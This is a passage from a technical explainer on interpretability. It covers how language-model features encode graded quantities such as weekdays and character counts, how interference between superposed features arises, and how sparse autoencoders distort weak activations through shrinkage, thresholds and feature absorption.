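The onion edit also works in the largest networks, which do have a separate subspace for each position, so its success alone doesn't show that a network uses the onion code. The evidence that the small networks use it also depends on the failure of the other edits and on a decoding test. Probes that tried to read the whole sequence from the state at once failed, while probes that removed each symbol before looking for the next one succeeded. The small networks may use the onion code because they lack space for separate subspaces. By Csordás and colleagues' count, a network would need about 300 distinguishable directions to give every symbol its own direction at every position,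 but only 30 if strength represents the position.

These were small networks trained on an artificial task, and few current language models are recurrent. *Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain* (2026) extends the test to a recurrent network trained on natural words. In that network, strength decays with position, but the direction also rotates systematically. A description that includes both changes is more accurate than one based on strength alone.

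*Order by Scale* finds a related code in a small attention-only transformer, which represents order by the relative strengths of the vectors it adds together. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Learn Graded Latents for Relational Composition* examines how SAEs represent such a code in a toy transformer that copies ordered pairs. One learned feature tracks how much more the model attends to the first input than to the second, with a correlation of 0.807. Rescaling that feature alone swapped the order in 49.8% of all outputs, and in 77.8% of those where the feature was active.

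This is good evidence that the strength of a learned feature can represent a quantity that a model uses. If researchers recorded only whether the feature was on, as binary SAEs do, they would lose the information that determines the order. But both transformers were toy models, and researchers don't know how often large language models use such a code.

### Angle as a code for the day of the week

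Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, looked for quantities and sequences that need more than one direction. They grouped SAE features with similar directions, then reconstructed a model's states from one group at a time. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, one group arranged the days of the week in a circle, and another arranged the months in a circle. A further direction corresponded to intensity and set the circle's radius, so they suggest thinking of the shape as a cone. The angle gives the day, as Olah's definition would require, and the distance from the tip gives the intensity.

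On such a circle, a partial reading along one direction is ambiguous. If the seven days are evenly spaced, Tuesday and Thursday are each about 51 degrees from Wednesday, and the cosine of that angle is 0.62. A reading of 0.62 along the Wednesday direction could therefore come from Tuesday at full intensity, Thursday at full intensity or Wednesday at 62% intensity. A second reading, at right angles to the first, would distinguish them: −0.78 for Tuesday, 0.78 for Thursday and 0 for Wednesday.

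Engels and colleagues tested whether models use the circle by giving them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". They moved the state to another day's point on the circle and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the entire layer. They also tried points inside and outside the circle, and the answers suggested that Mistral 7B uses the angle to determine the day. However, Mistral 7B solved only 31 of the 49 weekday problems.

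Olah suggested that finding "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday on the circle of weekdays would be evidence of a continuous representation. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Wednesday" lay slightly towards Tuesday and "very late on Wednesday" slightly towards Thursday. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, reproduced these shifts in Llama 3.1 8B but doubt that they represent the time. Clock times shifted the model's state by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart, and phrases such as "very rainy" shifted the state about as far as clock times did.

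They then asked the model to complete sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the state up to halfway towards the next day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. An equal push along a direction outside the circle's plane that separated early times from late ones changed it by one to two hours. The time of day therefore seems to have its own direction, and the positions between days on the circle may not represent anything.

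The length of the representation was more informative. When a prompt gave two days equal weight ("Sometimes on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday"), the state usually stayed near the direction of one of them, but its distance from the centre was 21–27% smaller than when the prompt expressed certainty. This supports the idea that strength can express confidence, at least for days of the week, where the angle encodes which day it is.

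Earlier research had found that a model's answers changed smoothly as its state moved around the circle. Gupta and colleagues found the same at a late layer, close to the output, but at layer 2 the answers changed in steps, with little change near each day and rapid change between days. They read this as evidence for seven separate states, although they acknowledge that the cause of such steps is poorly understood. The result may not apply to curves for quantities such as temperature or colour, which, unlike days, are continuous.

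### Counting characters with overlapping features

Character counts are also whole numbers, but there are many more of them, and a model has to distinguish neighbouring counts. To predict line breaks in text with a limited line width, a language model needs to track how many characters the current line already contains. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) examines how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. A linear probe on an early layer predicted the count with an R² of 0.985, which looks like strong evidence that the state moves along a single direction as the line gets longer.

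The learned features were arranged differently. Ten of them responded to the count, each over its own range. For example, one fired at roughly 35 to 55 characters and another at roughly 45 to 65. The ranges overlapped, and they were wider at higher counts. At most counts, two features were active at once, both usually below their maximum.

In a toy example of how to read such activations, features A, B and C peak at 20, 40 and 60 characters, and each falls linearly to zero over 20 characters on either side.

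| Characters so far | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 30 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 40 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 50 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 60 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

At 30 characters, A and B each have an activation of 0.5, and together these values place the count midway between 20 and 40. B's 0.5 doesn't mean half of 40 characters or a 50% chance of 40 characters. B is also half-active at 50 characters, where C is active instead of A, so B's activation alone can't distinguish 30 from 50.

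To recover the count from the family, we can average the three peaks, weighted by activation:

count = (20A + 40B + 60C) / (A + B + C)

The count depends on the features' relative activations, so it stays the same if every activation halves. The total activation can therefore represent something else. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that in the real model it represents confidence in the count, though they did not study how the model handles uncertainty about the count.

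Changing the activation of B, one member of the family, has effects that would be puzzling if B measured an amount. At 30 characters, doubling B moves the estimate only to 33, and setting B to zero moves it to 20. B also rises and then falls as the count increases, whereas a feature for a quantity might be expected to keep rising or keep falling. An experimenter who varied the count only between 20 and 40 would see a steady rise and could easily mistake B for a measure of line length.

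The toy family also explains how a linear probe can do so well. In every row of the table, 20A + 40B + 60C equals the count. A linear probe would therefore read the count perfectly, even though no direction is reserved for it and B becomes less active as the line grows beyond 40 characters. A good linear probe shows that a quantity is easy to read from a layer, but not that the model represents it as strength along a single direction.

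A model might use ten features for one number because vectors along a single ray would have to differ greatly in length. Gurnee and colleagues point out that each step from one count to the next has to be large enough to stand out from noise, so with 150 counts, the longest vector would be about 150 times as long as the shortest. Transformers also rescale their states, which would remove much of the information in a vector's length. Along a curve that bends through several dimensions, vectors can have similar lengths and still be far enough apart to distinguish.

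The model also has to compare the count with the width of the line, and attention compares vectors by multiplying them. If the model stored both numbers as lengths along a ray, a nearly full line (40 of 45 characters) and a half-empty one (30 of 60) would both give a product of 1,800. If it places them along curves instead, it can rotate one curve until each count lines up with a slightly larger width, so that the product is highest when the line is nearly full. Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads that do this, each with a different offset.

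The researchers tested the whole curve, which lies mostly within six dimensions, by replacing the part of the state in those dimensions with its average for a different count. This was enough to change whether the model broke the line. Removing the six dimensions greatly affected the model's predictions only where the next token was a line break. Both results are good evidence that the model uses the curve. SAE-like dictionaries of different sizes also found features with similar ranges.

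In ordinary text, Gurnee and colleagues saw dozens of features that seemed vaguely related to line breaks. They could tell these features apart only after plotting their activations against the count on specially prepared text. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* repeats the study on openly available models and also finds features whose activations rise and fall with position. It compares these features with their automatic descriptions to show where the descriptions are wrong.

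### Mixed codes in other quantities

Curves like this seem to be common. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found them in Llama 3.1 8B for concepts including age, colour and temperature. They call such a curve or surface a "manifold". When they moved the state from one temperature to another, the model's words for the temperature changed smoothly. A real model may therefore have no single feature that rises with temperature like the one in the "cold", "mild" and "hot" example.

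Bhalla and colleagues distinguish two ways an SAE can represent a curve. The same few features can be active all along it, with their activations serving as coordinates, or different features can each cover a short stretch, as in the character-counting family. A half-active feature is a coordinate in the first case, while in the second it is a sign that the state is partway along a stretch. They found that SAEs mix the two, using many redundant features, some selective and others not. They argue that this is one reason steering a model with a single feature often works badly, since changing one feature pushes the state off the curve instead of along it.

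*Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (2026) compares several quantities in Gemma and Qwen models. One of them is the depth of nested brackets. In an SAE on Gemma 2 2B, one feature fires only at depth zero, another rises steadily with depth, and others peak at particular depths. So one feature's activation strength can track a quantity while other features mark particular values of it.

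The size of a written number is a more obvious quantity than bracket depth, but its features are much less orderly. The main direction accounts for only 40–62% of the variance, compared with more than 90% for bracket depth in the middle and later layers, and the features' tuning curves are erratic. We can't interpret a half-maximum activation of such a feature as a smaller number or as a position between two others without measuring how the feature responds across the whole range of numbers.

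## How much of a weak activation is interference from other features?

An erratic tuning curve, like those for written numbers, may reflect interference from other features as well as the property on the horizontal axis. We could calculate this interference exactly if we knew every feature's direction and value. Nobody knows these for a large language model, so the clearest results come from small networks in which researchers chose the features themselves.

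### What a single reading contains

If a layer's state h is the sum of each active feature's direction w times its value f, reading feature i along its own direction gives

wᵢ · h = fᵢ |wᵢ|² + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (wᵢ · wⱼ) fⱼ

If every direction has length 1, the reading for feature i is its own value plus the sum, over the other active features, of each one's value times its overlap with feature i. The overlap is the cosine of the angle between the two directions. Suppose an aircraft carrier feature has a value of 5 and an overlap of 0.1 with the Space Shuttle feature. The shuttle reading then rises by 0.5, even if the text has nothing to do with spaceflight. With an overlap of −0.1, it would fall by 0.5.

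A shuttle reading of 0.5 could therefore occur because other features raised the reading when the shuttle feature was absent, or lowered it when the feature's value was 1.

### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to squeeze a list of features x into fewer dimensions and then recover it:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The columns of W are the feature directions, and b holds the biases. Each feature was usually zero and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. In a network with two dimensions for five equally important features, each active 5% of the time, the directions formed a regular pentagon.

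If five features have directions of length 1 arranged in a pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart and have a dot product of 0.31, while non-neighbouring directions are 144 degrees apart and have a dot product of −0.81. When only feature 1 is active, with a value of 1, its two neighbours each read 0.31 and the other two features each read −0.81, which the ReLU sets to zero. A bias of −0.31 removes the neighbours' false readings but also lowers feature 1's reading from 1 to 0.69.

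With two active features, the result depends on which two they are:

| Active features, each with a value of 1 | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Feature 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 and 5 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When features 2 and 5 are active, the decoder outputs zero for both and a nonzero activation only for feature 1, which is absent. A better decoder wouldn't help, because directions 2 and 5 add up to 0.62 times direction 1, the same state that feature 1 produces when it is active alone at 0.62.

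The network can tolerate this because when each feature is active 5% of the time, two or more are active together on only about 2% of inputs. The trained networks also rescale their weights to compensate for the signal that the bias removes. In the pentagon, making the directions 20% longer and setting the bias to −0.45 would bring the reading for a true value of 1 back to 1. But a true value of 0.5 would give a reading of only 0.28, and any true value below 0.31 would give a reading of zero. The false activation of feature 1 would rise from 0.31 to 0.45.

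Interference can also make a strong feature look weak. Shi and colleagues consider three features in a plane, 120 degrees apart, so that each pair overlaps by −0.5. A feature that is active alone is read correctly at any strength, with no bias. But if one feature has a value of 1 and another 0.8, their readings drop to 0.6 and 0.3. If all three are equally active, they cancel out, and the state is the same as when no feature is active.

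### A million features in 4,096 dimensions

We can extend the calculation to a layer of realistic size by treating the directions as random. Suppose a layer with 4,096 dimensions stores a million features in random directions of length 1, and 100 of them are active, each with a value of 1. The overlap between two random directions is zero on average, with a standard deviation of 1/√4096, or about 0.016. An inactive feature's reading is the sum of 100 such overlaps, so its standard deviation is ten times as large, about 0.16.

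This noise is small compared with a true value of 1, but it affects almost a million inactive features. A reading of 0.5 is 3.2 standard deviations above zero, and about 690 inactive features would exceed it by chance. Only 100 features are active, so most readings above 0.5 would come from inactive features. About one inactive feature would read above 0.75.

Half of the inactive features would read above zero, whereas fewer than 300 features were active on an average token in the million-feature SAE of Templeton and colleagues. A bias of −0.56 would bring the toy layer down to about 270 active readings:

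| Activation after the bias | Features that are really inactive | Features that are really active | Share that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | 157 | 1 | 1% |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 11 | 5 | 29% |
| Above 0.2 | 1 | 94 | 99% |

Interference alone could therefore produce a decline in specificity like that of the Arabic-script feature. But random overlaps don't depend on meaning, so the weak activations in this toy layer would fall on arbitrary subjects. Random interference doesn't explain why many of the weak activations in Claude 3 Sonnet fell on related subjects, such as other San Francisco landmarks.

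The calculation assumes that the directions are random and unrelated to which features are active together, that every active feature has the same value, and that each reading uses the feature's own direction. The assumption of equal values makes a large difference because the noise depends on the squares of the values. One feature with a value of 10 causes as much noise as 100 features with a value of 1. If the 100 values instead followed an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, more than 10,000 inactive features would read above 0.5.

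### How a trained encoder can do better

Spacing the directions more evenly would barely reduce the average noise. Shi and colleagues give a lower bound on the total squared overlap among d directions of length 1 in m dimensions, counting each pair in both orders:

Σᵢ≠ⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ)² ≥ d(d − m) / m

For five features in two dimensions, the bound is 7.5, and features arranged as a regular pentagon meet it exactly. For a million features in 4,096 dimensions, random directions come within half a percent of the bound.

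A nonlinear readout recovers much more of each feature than a linear one. Suppose two features point in opposite directions along a single dimension, and each is on for 5% of inputs. Shi and colleagues show that the best linear readout recovers half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are. A pair of ReLUs, one for each direction, recovers about 95%, because it fails only when both features are on.

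The encoder can also read a feature along a different direction from the one the decoder writes it along. The interference from feature j in feature i's activation then depends on how much i's reading direction overlaps with j's writing direction. This overlap can be close to zero even when the two features' writing directions overlap.

Overlap is also harmless between features that are never active together. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, therefore define the "effective interference" between two learned features as a product of three factors:

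Iᵢⱼ = ρᵢⱼ πᵢⱼ Mᵢⱼ

Here ρ is the orientation (the overlap between the two decoder directions), π is how often both features are active, and M is the average product of their activations when they are. Very different pairs can have the same effective interference:

| Pair | Overlap ρ | Both active (π) | Average product M | Effective interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never active together | 0.5 | 0% | none | 0 |
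| Rarely active together, but strongly | 0.5 | 0.1% | 20 | 0.01 |
| Often active together, but weakly | 0.05 | 10% | 2 | 0.01 |

Costa and Tolooshams trained four SAE designs on a middle layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model. Each SAE had 16,384 features, with about 40 active at a time. During training, the total squared overlap between decoder directions rose, while squared effective interference fell from its peak. Training had apparently separated the features that fire together and allowed the others to overlap.

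In the versions with separate encoder and decoder directions, interactions between features amounted to about 40–50% of the reconstruction's squared length. Positive and negative interactions partly cancelled, leaving a net contribution of 15–25%. But for pairs that were often or strongly active together, the encoder of one feature barely responded to the decoder direction of the other. Comparing only the decoder directions would therefore overestimate how much these features interfere with each other's activations.

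This is encouraging, but it covers only interference between features the SAE has learned. A model feature the SAE has missed can still leak into the activations of others, and these measurements wouldn't detect it.

In versions that used the same directions for encoding and decoding, the learned biases closely matched the values needed to cancel the average interference each feature received while active. But a bias can't adapt to individual tokens. If a feature receives 0.2 of interference on half of the tokens where it is active and 0.6 on the rest, a bias of −0.4 corrects the average but leaves every reading wrong by 0.2.

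When Costa and Tolooshams instead let the encoder rescale its readings, it tended to scale down the readings of features that received positive interference. By their formula, if a feature has an average activation of 2 and receives 0.5 of interference from other features, the encoder should multiply that feature's readings by 0.8.

### Lower outputs as a response to leaks

In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) found a similar reduction in a network with 50 neurons that had to output the ReLU of each of its 100 inputs. Each input was nonzero 2% of the time, with a random value between −1 and 1.

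When the researchers trained the network on squared error, it computed half of the inputs perfectly and ignored the rest. When they used the fourth power of the error, which penalises large mistakes more heavily, it computed all 100 about equally well. Each input activated a set of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belonged to the sets of 10 to 12 inputs. To check that these sets identified the inputs, the researchers moved one input's neuron activations onto another input's set. In every case, the network's highest output was then the one for the second input.

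They also varied one input at a time and found that its output rose with a slope of about 0.81 instead of 1. Their explanation is that an active input leaks through the shared neurons into the outputs of inactive inputs. Lowering every output reduces these leaks but makes the active input's output slightly too small.

A simplified calculation shows how this trade-off could produce such a slope. Suppose one input has a value of 1, its own output is c, and each of the other 99 outputs receives a leak of εc. The total error is

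(1 − c)⁴ + 99(εc)⁴

The best choice of c is 1 without leaks and 0.81 if ε is 0.107. Real leaks vary between outputs, so this is only a rough guide to their size.

This attenuation is too uniform to explain most partial activations. Every output had nearly the same slope, so dividing by 0.81 would undo the effect for an input that is active alone. It lowers the whole scale, and can't explain why a feature fires at a tenth of its maximum on one token and at full strength on another. The result also depends on an unusual loss function. (The penalty in an SAE's loss shrinks activations as well, for a different reason.)

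### When interference reinforces the signal

So far, this section has treated interference as noise for the network to suppress. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) found in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* that interference can be useful when features tend to occur together. They trained networks like those of Elhage and colleagues on Wikipedia passages, representing each passage as a list of which of 10,000 common words it contained. Each word was a feature, so the researchers knew all the features, and these were correlated as words are in real text.

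Words that occur together tended to have overlapping directions. For example, the direction for "December" overlapped with the one for "Christmas", which helped the network reconstruct "Christmas" when both words were present. When all the months were present, their contributions to "Christmas" nearly cancelled out.

The word "Beatles" and the surnames of the band's members show how much a feature can depend on interference. When one of these words was the only active feature, the network recovered almost none of that word's variance, but it recovered more than half in real passages. The surrounding words improved the reconstruction of "Beatles" in 81% of the held-out passages that contained it.

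Suppose "Beatles" adds only 0.4 to its own reading, three related words each add 0.3, and the bias is −0.7:

| Words present | Sum before the bias | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| "Beatles" alone | 0.4 | 0 |
| The three related words without "Beatles" | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| "Beatles" and the three related words | 1.3 | 0.6 |

In this toy example, most of the correct "Beatles" activation comes from interference. The 0.2 in the middle row comes entirely from interference, yet it is good evidence that the passage is about the Beatles. A larger negative bias would remove this false activation but also weaken the correct one. Prieto and colleagues found that related words reinforced one another in their networks, while the ReLU and a negative bias suppressed many false activations.

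Constructive interference was strongest when the network had few dimensions or when training penalised large weights, as language-model training often does, but it wasn't the main mechanism for most words. In a network with 800 dimensions, a linear readout could recover 522 words to the researchers' standard, while 4,073 overlapping words needed a nonlinear one.

A weak activation can be both interference and a response to a related idea. The Golden Gate Bridge feature might fire weakly on other San Francisco landmarks because the model has learned overlapping directions for the bridge and those landmarks. We would then be wrong to dismiss the activation as noise just because it came from other features.

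*Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two reasons why features overlap. In incidental interference, unrelated features such as marine biology and abstract algebra share dimensions because they rarely occur together. Features such as the days of the week share dimensions because they are related, and this structural interference, unlike the incidental kind, does not fit the usual picture of meaningless noise.

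### How much of a neuron's activity comes from one feature?

A neuron that combines several features has the same problem as a reading along an overlapping direction. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, define an isolation score for how well a neuron isolates a feature:

s = (variance from the feature) / (variance from other features + background noise)

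A feature with a score of 1 accounts for half of the neuron's variance, one with a score of 4 for 80%, and one with a score of 9 for 90%. For each feature, the researchers use the neuron with the highest score.

The score is defined in a mathematical model and was not measured directly on real neurons. However, the model predicts a measurable correlation between neurons for the same feature in two independently trained networks. If both neurons have score s and the interference in one is unrelated to the interference in the other, their correlation is s/(1 + s). Isolated features should therefore produce neurons that match across networks.

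Dravid and colleagues looked for such neurons by running pairs of language models on about 10 million tokens and keeping the neurons that were each other's closest match. They also matched neurons in vision models. The number of matched neurons grew as a power of the total, with an exponent between about 0.5 and 0.7, so a network with ten times as many neurons would have only about three to five times as many matches.

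As the models grew, the matched neurons became more selective by several indirect measures, while the unmatched ones did not. In one test, the researchers used a single neuron's activations to pick out JavaScript from code in several languages. A matched JavaScript neuron had an F1 score of 0.98, where 1 means that it found all the JavaScript and nothing else. An unmatched neuron that also responded to JavaScript scored 0.09, barely better than the 0.06 from random selection. So at least some neurons are fairly free of interference, but their share of the total shrinks as models grow.

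A feature can have a high isolation score even if its weak activations are mostly interference, because strong activations contribute most of the variance. Suppose a feature adds 10 to a neuron's reading on 1% of tokens, and interference with a standard deviation of 0.5 affects every token. The isolation score is about 4, but almost every reading below 2 is interference. For the same reason, we can't infer much about the Arabic-script feature's weakest activations from its correlation of 0.91 with its counterpart in a second model.

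### Testing for interference in a real model

Comparing training runs could still help if researchers looked at the weak activations separately. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) similarly compared the weights that connect features in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, an informal note from Anthropic. They trained a toy network with 100 features and 20 dimensions twice, from different random starting points. The useful weights were clearly positive in both networks, while the weights that came from interference varied independently.

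By analogy, weak activations that appear in one language model but not in another trained on the same data might be interference, but the mismatch could also come from differences between the SAEs. Weak activations that appear in both models could still be interference, because constructive interference comes from correlations in the data and could easily recur.

A more direct test would determine whether a weak activation varies with specific overlapping features or with the concept itself. Subtracting the aircraft carrier feature from the layer's state and checking whether the shuttle reading falls isn't enough, because the interference formula guarantees that it will fall if the reading direction overlaps positively with the carrier direction, whatever the two features mean.

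Instead, an experimenter could look for features whose overlap with the shuttle feature doesn't match their relation to it in meaning. Suppose features for aircraft carriers, baking and airships each have a value of 5 in texts about those subjects, but only the first two overlap with the shuttle's reading direction. Ignoring the bias, the explanations predict different shuttle activations:

| Subject of the text | Overlap with the shuttle's reading direction | If the activation is interference | If it reflects resemblance without interference |
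|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft carriers | 0.1 | 0.5 | Weak |
| Baking | 0.1 | 0.5 | None |
| Airships | 0 | 0 | Weak |

The experimenter can't use the aircraft carrier text to tell the explanations apart, but can use the other two. The experimenter could also choose texts in which the baking feature is twice as strong. Interference would then double to 1, even though the texts would be no more related to spaceflight.

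None of the interference studies described above reports this test on a language model's activations, so the share of weak activations that comes from interference is unknown. The test is hard to run because researchers don't know a real model's true features. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) used SAE activations to estimate how many features a network represents, and its estimates had a correlation of 0.94 with the true numbers in toy models. An experimenter could likewise take the overlapping features from an SAE, but would miss interference from any feature the SAE had not learned. Suitable examples may also be scarce. If language models arrange related features in overlapping directions, as the networks of Prieto and colleagues do, few unrelated features will overlap as much as baking does in the table, and few related features will overlap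 as little as airships does.

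## How much of the gradation comes from the sparse autoencoder?

Researchers looking for interference usually get their features from an SAE, but the SAE also alters the activations they are trying to explain. It can lower an activation, set it to zero or move part of it into another feature. Some of these effects follow directly from the training loss, so we can work them out by hand.

### How the penalty lowers activations

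Researchers call the penalty in the usual SAE loss an L1 penalty. Take a single feature whose direction has length 1. If its true value is x and its activation is a, the loss is

(x − a)² + λa

The derivative with respect to a is −2(x − a) + λ, which is zero when

a = x − λ/2

Activations can't be negative, so the best activation is zero whenever x is below λ/2. An encoder can produce exactly this result with a bias of −λ/2 and a ReLU. If λ is 0.4, every activation loses 0.2 or drops to zero:

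| True value | Activation | Share lost |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.8 | 4% |
| 1 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 67% |
| 0.15 | 0 | 100% |

This effect, called shrinkage, distorts weak activations much more than strong ones. For example, doubling the true value from 0.3 to 0.6 quadruples the activation, from 0.1 to 0.4. But shrinkage can't explain why a feature fires weakly on the wrong text, because it only lowers activations that would exist without it.

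Templeton and colleagues list shrinkage among the limitations of their SAEs and believe it does significant harm. They tried a tanh penalty, which levels off at high activations. It improved their usual measures of quality but made the features less interpretable, and they don't know why.

*Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues) measures shrinkage with a score that is 1 when reconstructions have the right length on average and lower when they are too short. On a one-layer language model, ordinary SAEs scored below 1, and their scores fell as λ rose.

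Rajamanoharan and colleagues froze an ordinary SAE's directions and trained a new scale and shift for each feature, a more flexible correction than adding λ/2 back to every active feature. This removed the shrinkage but improved reconstruction only a little compared with a better design. They conclude that most of the better design's advantage comes from its directions, which adjusting the size of the activations cannot change.

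### Thresholds and competition

Their better design is the gated SAE. One part of its encoder, the gate, determines whether a feature is active, and another part estimates how strongly. The penalty applies only to the gate. Because both parts use the same direction for each feature, the design is equivalent to an encoder with a function called JumpReLU:

JumpReLU(z) = z if z is above a threshold θ, and 0 otherwise

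A pre-activation just above the threshold θ passes through in full, so if θ is 0.25, the feature can't have an activation of 0.1. The type of SAE therefore partly determines whether a feature has a "barely active" range.

Gated SAEs had almost no shrinkage and typically needed half as many active features for a comparable reconstruction. In a blind study, raters scored features from both designs as uninterpretable (0), possibly interpretable (1) or interpretable (2). Gated features scored 0.13 higher on average, with a confidence interval from 0 to 0.26. But the raters focused on the strongest examples, so we can learn little from the study about whether the weak activations improved.

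A TopK SAE has no such penalty, because its limit of k active features per token already produces the zeros. Suppose four features with directions at right angles have true values of 1, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.15. Three types of SAE could give quite different activations for the same token:

| Type of SAE | Feature A | Feature B | Feature C | Feature D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty, λ = 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 |
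| JumpReLU, θ = 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 |
| TopK, k = 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

In the TopK SAE, feature C is zero only because A and B are higher. If B were absent from the token, C would have an activation of 0.3, although nothing about C had changed. When few features are strongly active on a token, the SAE may also fill the remaining places with activations weak enough to be noise. Adding unrelated content to a text can therefore switch a TopK feature on or off without affecting the concept it represents.

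Quirke and colleagues also trained a variant called GroupMax, which divides the features into k fixed groups and keeps the highest activation in each. Whether a weak feature is kept therefore depends on which other features are in its group.

### Tilted directions and absorbed features

A learned direction may also be slightly tilted from the true one, as Bricken and colleagues suspect of theirs. Suppose it is tilted by 10 degrees towards an unrelated feature whose direction is at right angles to the true one. When the true feature has a value of 5 and the unrelated one is absent, the learned feature reads 4.92 (5 × cos 10°), a difference too small to notice. When the true feature is absent and the unrelated one has a value of 3, the learned feature reads 0.52 (3 × sin 10°). This weak activation looks just like interference, but a better SAE could remove it.

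It can be useful for a feature's encoder weights to point in a different direction from its decoder. Bricken and colleagues found that features with similar decoder directions, such as their three base64 features, had encoder weights that pointed further apart than their decoder directions, which reduced cross-talk. In a replication published alongside their paper, Neel Nanda found a median cosine of only 0.5 (an angle of 60 degrees) between a feature's encoder weights and its decoder direction. We therefore can't tell whether an encoder is wrong just by comparing it with the decoder.

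A more systematic distortion occurs when one concept implies another. For example, the word "short" always starts with S. Suppose a model represents "starts with S" and "short" along two directions at right angles, each with a value of 1. An SAE with a separate feature for each direction has a total activation of 2 on this word. A single feature that points along the sum of the two directions can reconstruct the same state with an activation of √2, about 1.41. This lowers the penalty, provided the general "starts with S" feature stays at zero on "short".

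Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, call this feature absorption. They demonstrated it on an artificial dataset with four features. An SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently. But when one feature occurred only alongside another, more general one, the SAE's general feature no longer fired where the specific one fired, and the specific feature's direction became a mixture of both.

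Chanin and colleagues found the same pattern in an SAE for the language model Gemma-2-2B. One learned feature fired on most words starting with S, with an F1 score of 0.81, but not on "short". A feature for the word "short" fired instead. Its direction contained only about a fifth as much of the "starts with S" direction as the first feature's did, but its activation was about five times as strong, so it contributed a similar amount of that direction. Removing the "short" feature greatly reduced the model's preference for S as the first letter, but removing it had no significant effect if the "starts with S" component was first taken out of its direction. The model was therefore using the information that "short" starts with S even though the first feature was at zero.

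Absorption in these examples is all or nothing, but it could also produce partial activations. Suppose the "starts with S" value on "short" is sometimes 1.3, and the specific feature always supplies 1. The general feature then only has to supply the other 0.3, so its weak activation wouldn't mean that the model was unsure of the first letter or that "short" was a poor example of a word starting with S.

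Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds that others had released. SAEs that used few features per token tended to have first-letter features that were rarely wrong but missed many words. With more features per token, the first-letter features tended to miss fewer words but fire wrongly more often. How specific a feature is therefore depends partly on a setting the researcher chose.

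There is a deeper difficulty, which even a perfectly trained SAE would face. An SAE assumes that the contributions of its features add up to the layer's state, but a model can use features that don't. Suppose "large" and "furry" have directions at right angles, and "bear" lies along 0.8 of the first plus 0.6 of the second. In a text about a bear, the state is exactly one unit of "bear". Later layers can read 1 along "bear", 0.8 along "large" and 0.6 along "furry", and one circuit might use the animal while another uses its size. But adding all three contributions gives twice the actual state, so an SAE has to divide it up somehow:

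| Division of the state | "Bear" | "Large" | "Furry" | Total activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Attributes only | 0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| Half of each | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 1.2 |

All three divisions reconstruct the state perfectly, and the L1 penalty is lowest for the one that uses the animal alone. A later circuit that reads the "large" direction receives 0.8 in every case. The activation of 0 or 0.4 depends on how the SAE divides the state, so it is a poor guide to how much "large" the model can read. We don't know how often language models use overlapping sets of features like this.

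### What changes in a new training run

If the SAE is responsible for a weak activation, training another SAE on the same model may change it. Bricken and colleagues found a more specific Arabic-script feature in their second run, but they had changed the model as well as the SAE, so this doesn't show whether the SAE was responsible for the weak activations. The typical feature in their first run had an activation correlation of 0.72 with its closest match in the second. This correlation, like the Arabic feature's, reveals little about the weak activations.

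In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained SAEs on ten language models, changing only the random seed between runs on the same model. Roughly half of the learned features had a match in another run. They counted two features as a match if their decoder directions had a cosine of at least 0.7, which allows an angle of up to 46 degrees. Even matched features could therefore have quite different weak activations, although they didn't compare activations level by level.

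Some strong activations also depend on the run. In many language models, a few coordinates take enormous values on certain tokens, often at the start of a text and largely regardless of the text's content. These massive activations can put most of a layer's variance along a single direction, the first principal component. This component accounted for between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers that Delisle and Tan studied.

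An SAE can reconstruct this component in many ways. For example, it can reconstruct the state (10, 0) from one feature with direction (1, 0) and an activation of 10, or from two features with directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), each with an activation of about 7.07, because their second coordinates cancel. The TopK constraint doesn't favour either solution if both use at most k features. The activations of 7.07 in the second solution are strong, but they depend on how this particular run divided up the component and don't measure any concept.

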